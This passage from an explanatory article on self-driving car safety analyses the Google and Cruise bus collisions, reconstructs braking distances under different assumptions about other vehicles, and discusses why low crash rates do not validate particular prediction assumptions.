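- **Legal safety:** The bus was lawfully driving straight on, so the Munich program would have rejected any plan that relied on it to slow down. But its lane rules cannot separate two vehicles that share one wide lane. Without a further rule, the area predicted for the bus would have covered the waiting Lexus as well.
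- **Likely behaviour:** The Honda check assumes that others keep their speed, so it would probably have masked the move. Under Bouton and colleagues' threshold, a plan that works only if the bus yields requires the software to be more than 99.99% sure that it will.

So even a crude prediction that the bus would keep a constant speed would probably have prevented this collision, which was partly caused by a more sophisticated prediction that allowed for the bus driver's reaction.

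### A bus whose front section was out of sight

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), filed with the US road safety regulator, describes the second collision. The bus was articulated, with two sections connected by a flexible joint. It was pulling out of a stop in front of the Cruise car, which at first detected both sections. As the bus moved into the car's lane, the rear section hid the front one. The bus then slowed, but the software calculated that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear section would follow it.

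The car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph (4.5 m/s), according to Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*. The collision slightly damaged the car's front fender. Cruise called the bus's behaviour "reasonable and predictable". A separate California filing, reported by Claims Journal (2023), places the collision on Haight Street, where the bus had stopped ahead of the car.

The bus driver did nothing unusual, but the software's physical model of the bus was wrong. The rear section of such a bus follows the front, but because the two are joined, the front also cannot drive on while the rear slows to a stop. The software should therefore have inferred the motion of the hidden front section from that of the visible rear section, but it did the reverse.

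Cruise had introduced the fault with a software release on 12 January 2023, and 300 vehicles were running affected versions at the time of the collision. It updated them all two days later, on 25 March, and filed the recall on 3 April. Its tests indicated that the error would not recur. Neither document explains how the new software predicts the motion of articulated vehicles.

### Which definitions would have made the Cruise car brake sooner?

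This is also a reconstruction, because Cruise gives neither the car's approach speed nor its distance from the bus. Based on the impact speed, the car needed another 1.7 m to stop if the bus was stationary and the car was braking at 6 m/s². If the car approached at 10 m/s, braking a sixth of a second sooner would have given it that distance.

The next table uses invented speeds of 10 m/s for the car and 5 m/s for the bus. The car responds and brakes as in the car-following example.

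| Assumption about the bus | Gap the car needs |
|---|---|
| it keeps its speed | 5.8 m |
| it brakes at up to 3 m/s² | 11.2 m |
| it brakes at up to 8 m/s² | 13.8 m |
| it may stop instantly | 15.3 m |

The worst-case game, RSS, the Safety Force Field and legal safety all allow for the vehicle ahead braking hard. Under any of them, if this assumption had been applied to the visible rear section of the bus, the car would have had to start braking while it still had room to stop, unless the bus had pulled out too close in front of it. The assumption applies whatever the reason the bus is slowing down. An assumption about drivers can therefore cover an error in the physical model, if it allows for a wide enough range of behaviour.

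The protection is incomplete if the same error affects the measurements. Suppose the software estimates that the bus is moving at 5 m/s when it has stopped. RSS then requires 13.8 m instead of 15.3 m, and in the worst case the car hits the bus at 4.3 m/s. This is close to the speed Cruise reported, but the match is a coincidence because the speeds in the example are invented.

A probabilistic check would likely have failed, because it would have taken its probabilities from the faulty model. Comparing predictions with what happens, as in the simulated U-turn, could have helped. A bus slowing at 2 m/s² is one metre behind the position predicted at constant speed after one second, and four metres behind after two. The car could have stopped relying on the prediction at that point, though perhaps not in time to avoid the collision.

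### Who hits whom

In both collisions, the automated car ran into the bus. In recent crashes involving large fleets, the other vehicle has usually hit the automated car. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026. In at least 60 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo.

| What happened | Crashes |
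|---|---|
| Hit from behind while stopped at a stop sign or traffic light | 24 |
| Hit from behind while moving | 13 |
| Hit from behind while yielding | 6 |
| Hit from behind after stopping for a passenger | 4 |
| Hit from behind in a line of stopped cars | 1 |
| Hit from another direction while stopped | 12 |
| Other crashes | 18 |

A car waiting at a red light can do little to avoid being hit from behind. The 13 crashes into a moving Waymo are harder to interpret, because the Waymo may have braked unexpectedly.

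*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an analysis of California reports from September 2014 to March 2017, in which most crashes were also rear-end collisions with the automated car in front, usually at or near a standstill. *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025) examined 322 California reports and found that rear-end crashes were frequent but severe crashes tended to happen at intersections.

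Automated cars can be hit from behind less often than human-driven cars even when being hit accounts for most of their rear-end crashes. In an analysis led by Eric Teoh and reported by Webull, Waymo's cars were 91% less likely than human drivers to run into the vehicle ahead and 40% less likely to be hit from behind. If human drivers had 100 crashes of each kind over some distance, Waymo's cars would have 9 of the first kind and 60 of the second. Being hit would then account for 87% of Waymo's rear-end crashes, compared with half for human drivers.

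Similar comparisons are impossible for most other companies. US rules require them to report crashes but not miles driven, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* by IIHS, an insurance industry research institute.

### Why a low crash rate does not show which assumptions are sound

Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes and 92% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same conditions, regardless of fault. This is strong evidence that the cars are safer overall, but much weaker evidence that any particular assumption about other road users is true. A false assumption causes a crash only when someone violates it and the car has too little room to avoid a collision.

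Google's record before February 2016 shows how long that can take. Pritchard reports that its cars had driven about 400,000 miles on city streets between September 2014 and November 2015 without causing a collision. But Google had only recently taught them to use the right-hand side of extra-wide lanes, according to Gizmodo's *What Google’s Self-Driving Car Team Learned From Hitting That Bus*. Most of those miles therefore gave little evidence of whether a bus would let a car back into the middle of such a lane.

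Cruise's cars had driven over a million miles without a driver and met articulated buses every day. The fault mattered only if the car first saw both sections of the bus, the rear section then hid the front one, and the bus braked close to the car within a few seconds. Suppose this combination occurs once every 10,000 miles. A million miles would then include about 100 cases, and even if none ended in a crash, the risk of a crash could still be as high as 3% per case. Some of the million miles were also driven with software that predated the fault, so they could not have revealed it.

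Other road users' caution can also hide a false assumption. If the bus driver in Mountain View had braked, there would have been no collision, and the software's prediction would have appeared correct. California DMV (2026) had received 915 collision reports by 9 January 2026, but it requires reports only for collisions that cause damage, injury or death, so its records omit cases where another driver avoided an automated car by braking hard.

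A low crash rate also does not show that a cautious assumption was necessary. A car may keep enough distance for a lead car braking at 10 m/s² and never meet one that brakes harder than 6 m/s². Its crash record would then have been the same with a shorter following distance.

Crash reports rarely fill these gaps. *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* could not trace how the cars had perceived the situation and reached their decisions, because outsiders could not see how the driving software worked. Investigating a false assumption would require the software's predictions, including those from encounters that ended without a collision.
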